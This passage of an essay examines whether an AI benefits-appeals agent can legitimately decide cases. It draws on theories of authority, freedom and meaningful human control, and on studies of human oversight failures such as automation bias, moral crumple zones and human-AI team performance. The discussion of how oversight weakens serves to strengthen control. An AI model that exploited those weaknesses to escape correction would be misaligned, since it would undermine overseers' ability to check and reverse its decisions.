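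One objection is that people who can't afford food need correct decisions more than authorised ones. Lazar accepts that unaccountable power might sometimes be the only way to achieve something important enough, as in a grave emergency. Otherwise, he thinks we should remove what makes such power objectionable, not merely outweigh it, if we can do so without sacrificing too much. Superior knowledge doesn't remove the objection. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could govern legitimately, and uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from expertise.

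But a parliament can authorise an agent by debating the rules, appointing the agent by statute and voting every year on whether to keep it. Lazar even considers governing by algorithm morally necessary for making people's online relationships freer and more equal. On his view, authorisation also weakens the complaint of someone whom the agent wrongly refuses, because people who authorise a government partly indemnify it against mistakes it makes while following proper procedures. His argument therefore supports human authority over the rules and over who applies them, but an agent authorised in this way could still decide every appeal.

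### The kindly master

An applicant might also object that her income shouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a master who has the right to whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, his slaves are fairly free, a conclusion some people find very hard to accept.

In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) describes the Roman view that a free person can make a standard range of choices, with the law's protection, whatever others want her to do. A slave lacks this freedom no matter how much the master allows. Pettit told Persuasion in an interview that to be free is to have no "boss". On this view, a person is less free if someone else has uncontrolled power over her, which Pettit calls domination, even if they never use it.

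If nobody can contest the agent's decisions, the applicant keeps her income only as long as the agent, or whoever controls it, continues to treat her well. She is therefore less than fully free even if she is always treated well. Rost draws the same conclusion about a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor whose decisions citizens cannot effectively contest.

It is less clear who the master is. It might be a minister or contractor who could rewrite the agent's instructions overnight or, if nobody could do that, the agent itself. But an agent that reliably applied only the published rules would be more like a law than a master.

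Lazar rejects this conception of freedom. He thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and that we should reduce the risk of wrongful interference instead. Enough of a person's neighbours could always gang up on her. He also thinks non-domination lumps together liberty, equality and self-determination, which explain more when we keep them separate. Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit discusses, traces much of the complaint to people's claims not to be inferior to others. If he is right, an agent that no person controls might trouble the applicant less than an officer who enjoys looking down on her.

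Even if Pettit is right, handing the case to an officer would not free the applicant. An officer with wide discretion is more like the kindly master than an agent that applies fixed rules is. The applicant would gain more from a tribunal that can overturn the decision and a public that can replace the agent.

### Doing something and having it done

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. A person in the tank could seem to be writing a great novel and not know that it was unreal. Nozick thought we would have reason not to plug in, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. He then imagined a result machine, which would bring about in the real world whatever a person would have produced. He thought we would still be missing something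 if we let it act for us. He suggested that perhaps we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

An AI system that decides better than people do resembles a result machine. If people cared only about results, they would have no reason to refuse to let it run their lives. Most people seem to think they have a reason, which suggests that they also care about something else. This isn't conclusive, since they may just doubt that the machine would work. But it would be strange if parents saw no difference between raising their children and having a machine raise them equally well.

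A more serious difficulty is that Nozick was writing about people's own lives. Suppose the head of appeals insisted on deciding cases because she found it fulfilling, and more applicants lost money as a result. She would be like a surgeon who operates by hand on patients who would be safer with a robot. The value of acting gives people a reason to run their own lives, and perhaps to take part in running their country, but it hardly gives officials a reason to decide about other people.

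T. M. Scanlon explains the value of choice in more detail in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Choosing has instrumental value when it helps someone get what she wants, as when she picks a meal she will enjoy. It has representative value when she wants the result to express something about her. A present for her husband means more if she chose it. It has symbolic value when other people would take her lack of choice as a sign of incompetence, which is one reason adults don't want their parents to pick their careers.

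A good enough AI system might predict which meal a person would enjoy better than she can, which could remove the instrumental value of choosing it herself. But finding a nicer present for her to give wouldn't remove the representative value of choosing one herself. The effect on symbolic value is harder to predict, because that value depends on what people expect adults to decide for themselves. If AI systems picked everybody's career, perhaps nobody would feel singled out.

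At the benefits office, the applicant often has the best claim to make a choice. If she could spend her allowance on a carer or on equipment, the agent would treat her as incompetent by picking for her, even if it knew which would suit her better. Scanlon's account doesn't give the officer a claim to pick for her either. But citizens might want their welfare rules to express what they think they owe one another, as a present expresses affection. They would then have a reason to write the rules themselves, even if the agent could write better ones.

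### The case for deferring

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another's. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate for a person if following its directives would lead her to act better on the reasons that already apply to her than trying to follow those reasons directly would. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates this with two farmers who agree that they should divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They ask an arbitrator and follow her ruling instead of their own judgment. She would be no use to them if she only told them to divide it fairly, because they already agree on that.

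The head of appeals already has a reason to allow valid appeals and refuse invalid ones. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 appeals wrong. She reads them all too and disagrees with the agent about 50, of which she is right about 12 and the agent is right about 38. If she overrode the agent in all 50, she would correct 12 mistakes and add 38, raising the total from 20 to 46. By her own standards, she does better to follow the agent even when it seems wrong to her.

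Raz concedes that his account may seem to require too little. For example, it doesn't require the public to have authorised the agent. But anyone who wants to add such requirements has to explain why they justify the losses they cause. If the agent would give a family the money it is entitled to, it seems perverse to let an official refuse it just so that a human makes the final decision.

Raz's independence condition limits his account to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. A matchmaking service might find a woman a better husband than she would find herself, but it doesn't follow that she should marry whomever it picks. Raz can therefore agree with Nozick that people should run much of their own lives, even if someone else would run them better.

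A disability appeal probably isn't a matter of this kind. A person can live her own life without deciding whether a stranger's medical report meets the conditions. How generous a country should be to disabled people is a better candidate. Lazar's view could be put in Raz's terms by saying that it is better for communities, too, to settle some matters themselves.

The account also fits the head of appeals better than it fits the applicant. The agent gives the head of appeals a verdict to follow, but it only refuses to pay the applicant, without telling her to do anything. Justifying the refusal to her requires the further claim that she has a reason to accept a fair system even when she loses.

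Someone also has to know that the agent deserves to be followed. Rost notes that, on Raz's account, people subject to an authority don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to evaluate its performance independently. In the imagined office, judges re-examine a sample of cases. Without them, the head of appeals couldn't know whether deferring to the agent reduced or increased her mistakes.

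### Choices that nobody should have to make

Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and whoever decides must sacrifice one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the other. Danaher takes this point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If someone thinks he got married on a Friday and then learns that it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears. If he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and picks Aruba, he still has some regret about New York.

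People cope with tragic choices by denying that they are tragic, by passing them to someone else or by taking responsibility for them. Denial requires ignoring the truth. Passing the choice on can leave others with the distress, as happens to content moderators who look at traumatic posts so that the rest of us don't have to. People who take responsibility may face blame for choices that had no right answer. A machine that can't suffer could make the choice without anyone bearing this burden. But people get the full benefit only if they accept that no human will be held responsible.

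Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also wants people to keep enough decisions to exercise their moral judgment. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher agrees that people can be responsible for choosing to delegate, but that choice may be blameless. The farmers can be right to go to the arbitrator without having to answer for how she divides the field. Danaher also doubts that anyone should have to bear responsibility for the outcome of a truly tragic choice.

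This is persuasive about an exhausted doctor but less so about governments, although Danaher thinks their decisions about scarce resources are often tragic. Deciding how much to spend on disabled people and how much on children is a tragic choice, but Lazar thinks a community has to authorise choices of this kind. Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better because it doesn't make the trade-off explicit. If a government allocated money this way, the people who lost out wouldn't know what had been funded instead, and would find it hard to argue for a different allocation next year.

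Danaher also treats the distress mostly as a burden on the person who decides. But if a tragic choice leaves an obligation unmet, the doctor owed that obligation to someone. The dead patient's family may want to hear from a person who understands what they lost. In any case, an ordinary disability appeal is not usually tragic, because the law has already settled who qualifies.

### Whether gaps are a problem at all

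In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) grants for the sake of argument that these gaps occur and asks why they would matter. One worry is that people will take less care if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs replies that careless and malicious people remain blameworthy however unpredictable the system is, so a gap could occur only where people had taken proper care.

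The other worry is about respect. Königs quotes Sparrow's view that if nobody is responsible for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". Königs thinks this matters little compared with what else is at stake in war, and that if we had to choose between expressing respect and saving a single life, we should obviously save the life. Königs also argues that we can express respect in other ways, such as with a monument or a minute's silence, and that the absence of a responsible person is disrespectful only by convention, which people could change. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth without anyone to blame, and that a programmer can stop a fault recurring by repairing it, without anyone being punished.

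Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words. For Königs, a gap exists whenever a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible, whether or not that is a problem. If the definition also required it to be a problem, he says, he would claim that there are no gaps.

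Königs is surely right that saving a life matters more than sending a message. But this doesn't settle what to do when we can show respect without giving up much. It also doesn't help Königs's argument much that the meaning of an act is conventional, since insults get their meaning from convention too and still hurt people who know the language. Monuments and funerals have a more practical drawback, which is that they don't give a soldier's relatives anyone to ask why the weapon fired.

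Königs is also writing about blame. Even if a refusal doesn't have to be anyone's fault, the office may still owe the applicant a person who can answer for it.

### How much human involvement each reason requires

Of these arguments, only the one about someone who could have decided otherwise, taken literally, requires an officer to make every decision. But if an officer can reopen any refusal and decide it afresh, an applicant who wants an answer from a person can get one.

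| Reason | A person in every decision? | People choosing the rules? | People able to change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant needs an answer from someone who could decide otherwise | No, if a person can reopen any case on request | Not necessarily, but someone must be able to defend the rules | Yes, in individual cases |
| Public power needs authorisation | No, once the public has authorised the agent | Yes, directly or through representatives | Yes, so that the public can withdraw its authorisation |
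| Dependence on goodwill reduces freedom | No, and an officer with wide discretion may make it worse | Yes, to the extent needed to control those in power | Yes, this is the main requirement |
| Acting and choosing have value in themselves | Only in decisions about one's own life | Yes, if people value governing themselves together | Yes, for people who want to go back to deciding for themselves |

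The opposing arguments also leave some work for people. On Raz's account, someone must be able to check the agent's record and stop following the agent if that record gets worse. Before people delegate a choice, Danaher wants them to discuss openly whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency.

An officer who would do worse than the agent if she decided every case can still improve its decisions, as long as she can tell which few to change. The head of appeals overrode the agent 38 times too often, but an officer who can reopen cases doesn't have to act on every disagreement. Suppose she reopens only refusals where the applicant brings evidence that the agent never saw. If she reverses ten of them and is right about nine, the agent's 20 mistakes fall to 12.

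## Meaningful human control

An officer who can reopen a few of the agent's refusals has some control over it, but she may not have enough to be responsible for what it decides. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced a similar problem with soldiers and commanders, and called the control they wanted to keep "meaningful". Philosophers have since defined meaningful human control more exactly, as the kind of control that keeps humans morally responsible for an autonomous system's behaviour.

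### From a weapons campaign to general use

Article 36, a British campaign group, made the phrase "meaningful human control" prominent in a series of papers from 2013 onwards. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, trace the idea to two premises, that machines should not use force without any human control and that some human control is too slight to count as meaningful. For example, a soldier who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts him, without really understanding the situation, has little control over the attack.

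Many governments that had been unenthusiastic about proposals for a pre-emptive ban quickly welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control". It allowed for some autonomy in weapons, non-specialists could understand it, and diplomats could use it without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means. The lack of an exact definition of "meaningful" presumably also helped.

The United States prefers the term "judgment". A 2012 Defense Department directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment can come much earlier than control. A commander might judge carefully whether to launch a weapon that she cannot redirect or recall. The appropriate level of judgment about each target might also turn out to be low. The disarmament researcher Kerstin Vignard favoured "control" partly because she found "judgment" more passive.

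Governments also disagree about whether to have binding rules. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) treats it as evidence of broad support for international controls. But the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and their review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome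 and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Researchers have applied the idea of meaningful human control to cars, medical robots and decision-support software. It matters less where a person still directs every movement. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that surgical robots usually copy the surgeon's hand movements, so the surgeon is clearly in control. The benefits agent is a harder case because no officer guides its decisions.

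### Guidance control

Most later work builds on the account in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The account starts from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that someone is morally responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions.

One condition for a person to be responsible for an action is that the process leading to it responds to reasons. The process must allow her to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a fairly wide range of circumstances. Suppose a woman with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help. She knows she ought to go out, but her phobia makes this extremely difficult, so she may not be responsible for staying inside.

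The other condition is that the process is her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she is still responsible for the result. But if someone has brainwashed her, her behaviour may respond very well to reasons that aren't hers.

Fischer and Ravizza don't require an action to be free of outside causes. This helps Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because it means a person can still be responsible for a result when a machine comes between her and it. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, so when the head of appeals uses the agent, the two conditions apply to her and the agent together. Responding to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and owning the process becomes the tracing condition.

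### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change with the relevant human reasons, so getting the right result is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, turns off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play while she was making coffee, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer then does win this year's match. Her belief is true and well grounded, but she doesn't know that he has won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

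A machine can be right by luck in a similar way. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by the snow in the background. It did well as long as the wolves were in snow and the huskies weren't, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The benefits agent that learned to discount letters from a new clinic made the same kind of mistake. It judged claims by where the letter came from instead of how ill the patient was, and nobody could see this while most of the clinic's patients happened to have weak claims.

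The system has to track facts about the world as well as people's reasons. If an applicant's medical evidence were stronger, the agent should pay her. If the legislature extended the allowance to people with chronic pain, the agent should start accepting their claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities and sometimes make mistakes, but somebody has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

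They deliberately leave open whose reasons count, which might be those of users, designers or legislators. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws even if its driver interprets them differently, so it can go against her wishes and still be under meaningful human control. Engineers also don't always have to improve the car. If it can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give it a separate lane. Similarly, the benefits office could send files with crooked scans to an officer instead of the agent.

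### Proximal and distal reasons

People often have several reasons for the same action. A car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway to get home for an early night, so that she can do well at work the next day. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who give this example, arrange such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as leaving the motorway, are simpler and usually closer in time to the action. Distal reasons, such as doing well at work, are broader and further away. Calvert reports that researchers also place different people on this scale, with the driver near the car and society's norms and values further away.

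A system can track proximal reasons but not distal ones. Baum and colleagues describe a car that brakes, merges and gives way when it should, but drives as if its owner wanted to get home quickly, although she wants to get home safely.

Suppose the agent in the benefits office gives applicants 14 days to send missing documents and refuses those who miss the deadline. The office has good reason to set deadlines, but people in hospital often miss them. Over a year, the agent turns away many applicants because they were too ill to reply, which defeats the purpose of a disability allowance. An officer who checked each refusal against the deadline might never notice this. That is one reason Baum and colleagues want people to set out such purposes before an agent starts work.

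### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person, such as a designer, commander or user. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately blame or resent her for those effects.

Airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft in an emergency, and pilots normally defer to them when there are only seconds to spare. A pilot may then be unable to prevent a collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say he can still be responsible if he could have checked earlier whether the equipment would let him do his duty but didn't. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, so one of them may be responsible instead.

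This means that people can exercise control well before the event. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep enough control over autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody approves each attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro, among others, insists that a person must decide shortly before each one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person needn't be close to the attack, but doubt that present procedures are enough. A general would have to judge whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. She may not understand the weapon well enough to judge these things, or may not feel that its actions are hers. Making her officially responsible doesn't fix either problem.

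The driver of a car that mostly drives itself may be in a similar position. If advertisements have convinced her that the car can handle everything, she may not realise that she has to watch the road, or that others will hold her responsible for a crash. Better training and licensing could help, but only if drivers are able to take over when necessary.

For the benefits agent, the head of appeals is the natural candidate. She would need to know, for instance, that the agent sometimes misreads scanned reports, and to accept that applicants may blame her for its wrongful refusals.

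But tracing doesn't require it to be her. An engineer at the contractor who can't reverse a refusal, and whose name no applicant ever learns, could meet the condition. Tracing is therefore weaker than the accountability-preserving conception, which requires people with the authority to decide and a duty to answer for how they use it.

### One condition without the other

Tracking closely resembles alignment. A robot in an assistance game also adjusts its behaviour to what a person wants, and it can do so without anyone being answerable for it. Reasons aren't the same as preferences, and tracking rules out a match that depends on luck, but someone who wants AI to satisfy people's preferences will want a reliable match too. Tracing is closer to the accountability-preserving conception because it concerns who can answer for the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat both conditions as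 necessary, but a system can meet either one alone.

Suppose the agent decides appeals accurately and for the right reasons, and would adjust if the law or the medical evidence changed. The contractor's engineers know that it can't interpret X-rays and relies on the radiologist's written summary, but they think that whatever it does after delivery is the office's responsibility. The head of appeals accepts responsibility for the decisions but believes that the agent examines the X-rays itself. Nobody understands both the agent and their own responsibility for what it does, so the office satisfies tracking but not tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between a weapon's programmers and its commanders, and conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

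In another office, the agent refuses everyone who misses the 14-day deadline, including people in hospital, and the contractor can't change this for a year. The head of appeals knows this and thinks it is wrong to refuse people in hospital. She has no staff to find and reverse these refusals, but she keeps using the agent because without it all applicants would wait two years for a decision. She explains this to the tribunal and accepts that the people it refuses may blame her. This office satisfies tracing but not tracking, at least for hospital stays. If she had the staff to reverse these refusals, the office as a whole would track the reason that the agent misses.

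On this account, neither office has meaningful human control, but the head of appeals in the second office seems clearly responsible for what it does. She may even have made the right choice. This suggests that tracing identifies who is responsible, and that tracking measures something other than responsibility.

### Whose reasons the system tracks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who wants to make an unlawful attack. She knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what she hoped. They say the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

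Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that tracking should involve normative rather than motivating reasons. A motivating reason is whatever leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

Theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's have to be about normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If the tracking condition rests on these theories, a system must respond to what people have good reason to do. The commander's weapon then fails the condition because it doesn't respond to decisive reasons against the attack, even though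 the commander is obviously to blame for the attack.

This makes tracking a better safeguard against bad commanders, but it creates another problem. Some reasons are agent-relative, which means that they apply to a particular person. A man may have a reason to visit a woman because she is *his* mother. Others are agent-neutral. If his only reason is that the visit would make someone happy, then anyone who could produce as much happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

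1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

Suppose the agent pays an applicant because she is too ill to work and would otherwise go hungry. That is a reason for the head of appeals to want her to have the money, but also equally a reason for the engineer, the minister and her neighbours. We therefore can't tell which of them controls the agent by seeing that it responds to this reason. The same problem arises even if only some reasons are agent-neutral, as long as those are the ones that matter in the case.

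One solution is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody. We could then ask whether the agent's decisions would change if the head of appeals changed her mind. Veluwenkamp objects that theories of individual responsibility would no longer support this version of the account. This version could also make decisions worse. If an agent more accurate than the head of appeals adopted her view whenever they disagreed, it would be much more clearly under her control, but it would make more mistakes.

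Another response is to deny that the relevant reasons are agent-neutral, but Veluwenkamp thinks this is a drawback because so many moral theories include agent-neutral reasons. He prefers to give up the second premise. Tracking would then concern only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

### Reasons that come with a role

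Baum and colleagues agree that systems should track normative reasons, but they think tracking can still help to show who is responsible. In their view, an agent should track the reasons that come from the role of the person it works for. A research-group leader has to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to a particular institution, and has to make time for certain students because she supervises them. Confidentiality becomes part of her agent's instructions through her role, even if anyone can see its value, so the agent is tracking *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues concede that this works only where somebody has such a role.

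The reply is fairly convincing for the benefits office. The head of appeals has to consider each applicant's evidence and treat similar cases alike. The engineer has to build a reliable system, and the minister has to control spending. If the agent kept giving weight to an applicant's evidence even when that raised costs, this would suggest it was doing the head of appeals' job and not the minister's.

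But suppose she retires and the office leaves her post empty. The agent still considers the evidence and treats similar cases alike, exactly as before, so it still tracks the reasons that belong to the post, even though nobody holds it. A similar problem arises if three deputies share the post, because it gives them all the same reasons. Tracking these reasons can therefore identify the post, but not who holds it or whether anyone does.

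Baum and colleagues could answer that their account doesn't apply to a role held in name only, because they also require the person in charge to be genuinely involved, by inspecting what the agent has done and revising its instructions. This requirement is sensible, but it means we know she is responsible because of what she does and understands. We would have to check this even if the agent tracked her role perfectly, and that check would be very like tracing.

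A utilitarian might object that roles only divide up work that everybody has reason to want done. On this view, the head of appeals should consider the evidence because people get better decisions if somebody has that job, and anyone else has just as much reason to want the evidence considered. The role then assigns her a task without giving her a reason that is fundamentally hers. This might be enough for the applicant, who wants to know whose job it was to prevent the mistake. But the applicant could learn that from a list of staff duties, without knowing what the agent tracks.

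Veluwenkamp's preferred solution therefore still looks best, but under it meaningful human control does not unite the two conceptions of alignment. Tracking and answerability can each improve without the other. For example, an office could appoint an excellent head of appeals without making the agent any better at its job.

### Four design properties

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to "satisfy tracking and tracing". In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to turn the two conditions into properties that designers can work on. Their examples include a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and a hiring system that scores recorded interviews by analysing candidates' faces, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark for the interviews, but neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the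 scores.

| Property | A problem it addresses | What it might mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| People define where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the AI stays within those limits | A system can do something that it ought not to do | The agent decides routine renewals and passes cases of terminal illness to an officer |
| People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The driver thinks the car is in control, while the car's software treats the driver as in control | The officers and the agent mean the same thing by a "substantial" impairment |
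| People have the ability and authority they need to act on their responsibility | A manager approves the hiring system's recommendations without assessing the candidates | The officer who answers for refusals can reverse them and has time to read the files |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who know they are responsible | Nobody can find the human decision that led to a bad result | Records show who chose the 14-day deadline, and that person knew whom it might hurt |

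The property about ability and authority says that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The employer in the hiring example has the authority to set the pass mark and decide whom to hire. But without an explanation of the scores, it may lack the ability to tell when the system has treated a candidate unfairly.

This rule brings the account closer to the accountability-preserving conception than tracing alone does. It would be wrong to hold the contractor's engineer responsible for refusals she can't reverse. The requirement for links to human decisions is also stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. Someone must be able to trace a particular outcome to the decisions behind it, and the people making those decisions must know at the time that they are responsible for them. But none of the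 properties gives an applicant the right to demand an answer.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system completely lacking any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four might still not be. They treat each property as a matter of degree and expect improvements in any of them to increase human control, but they don't say how much is enough. The right measurements depend on the system and its setting. If the office gives officers ten minutes per file instead of five, they can check the agent better. Nobody can tell from the four properties whether ten minutes is enough, or whether the extra time would make up for poorer records of who decided what.

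Some researchers have tried to measure meaningful human control in particular fields. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that rates how far each person involved can exert such control and turns the result into a score. Designers could use these scores to compare two cars, but a regulator would still have to choose the lowest score acceptable on public roads. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, however, expect a system's moral limits to stay blurred, because people disagree about them and moral considerations are difficult to quantify. They want people, not the AI, to decide when a system should go beyond its limits.

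The properties also don't prevent deliberate misuse. An employer could understand its hiring system perfectly, keep excellent records and still use the system to reject older applicants. A design can also give an officer the authority, information and time to correct the agent without making her good at correcting it. To find out whether she corrects the decisions that need it, researchers have to give people like her some wrong decisions and see what they do.

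## Whether human overseers really control the outcome

An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system. To correct the benefits agent, an overseer has to know enough to see that a decision is wrong, have the time to review it and the authority to change it, and be skilled enough to make a better one. An office can give someone that job and put her name on every letter without giving her any of these things, which leaves her answerable for decisions she doesn't control.

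### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator in this way protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident much worse, but they had acted on wrong information, and managers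 had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had full authority over the aircraft and a few minutes to use it, but years of automation had probably weakened their ability to fly manually. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but the two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died.

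American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that under these rules, when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be found to have malfunctioned.

She notes that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't conclude that it is a mistake or that operators are blameless. Not every failure produces a crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The public learned of those accidents only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. By contrast, within days of a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety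 driver might face charges. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's emergency braking was off. The driver had been looking down, so she may well deserve some of the blame, but she didn't choose to disable the emergency braking.

An officer who signs two hundred of the agent's refusals a day is in a similar position. When a refusal is wrong, the applicant can complain to the officer, but the people who could have prevented the mistake don't have to explain themselves.

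### People and AI compared with either alone

Elish chose her cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often overseers fail. We need experiments for that. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by almost a quarter of the typical spread of individual scores (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). They improved on the better performer when people were better than the AI, and fell short when the AI was better. Presumably someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong.

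Most of those systems were not generative AI. The same researchers now use AI agents to find and read new studies, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative systems alone. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The head of appeals could therefore truthfully say that her officers decide better with the agent's help, even if the agent would do better alone.

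Results varied widely around the average, and the tasks included writing and other creative work as well as decisions. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because it sets them against whichever did better in each experiment, and that better result may be partly luck. Still, two reviews of almost entirely different studies have found the same pattern.

Trials with doctors mostly fit it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. It also describes a trial published this year by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better in both arrangements than with conventional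 resources, but again the collaboration had no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

If these doctors had simply copied the machine, they would have matched its score. They must have rejected good advice at least some of the time, which is a less familiar failure of oversight than accepting bad advice. Reversing a correct decision harms an applicant as much as failing to notice a wrong one.

### Which mistakes reviewers catch

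The better-known failure is undue deference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises how the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, which is adopting that advice without checking it independently. They explain both by the way people divide limited attention. An officer with sixty files to review in one afternoon has to skip something, and it is sensible to skip checking the work of a usually reliable agent. Language models may make this worse because their advice comes with fluent explanations.

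*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026, shows how much presentation can matter. It had 46 physicians answer clinical questions with and without a language model, for a total of 736 paired answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with the model's help. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) then looked at cases where physician and model disagreed, and at whether the sources that the model cited seemed to support its answer:

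| The model's recommendation | What the physicians did | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Adopted it | 34% | 77% |
| Incorrect | Resisted it | 92% | 35% |

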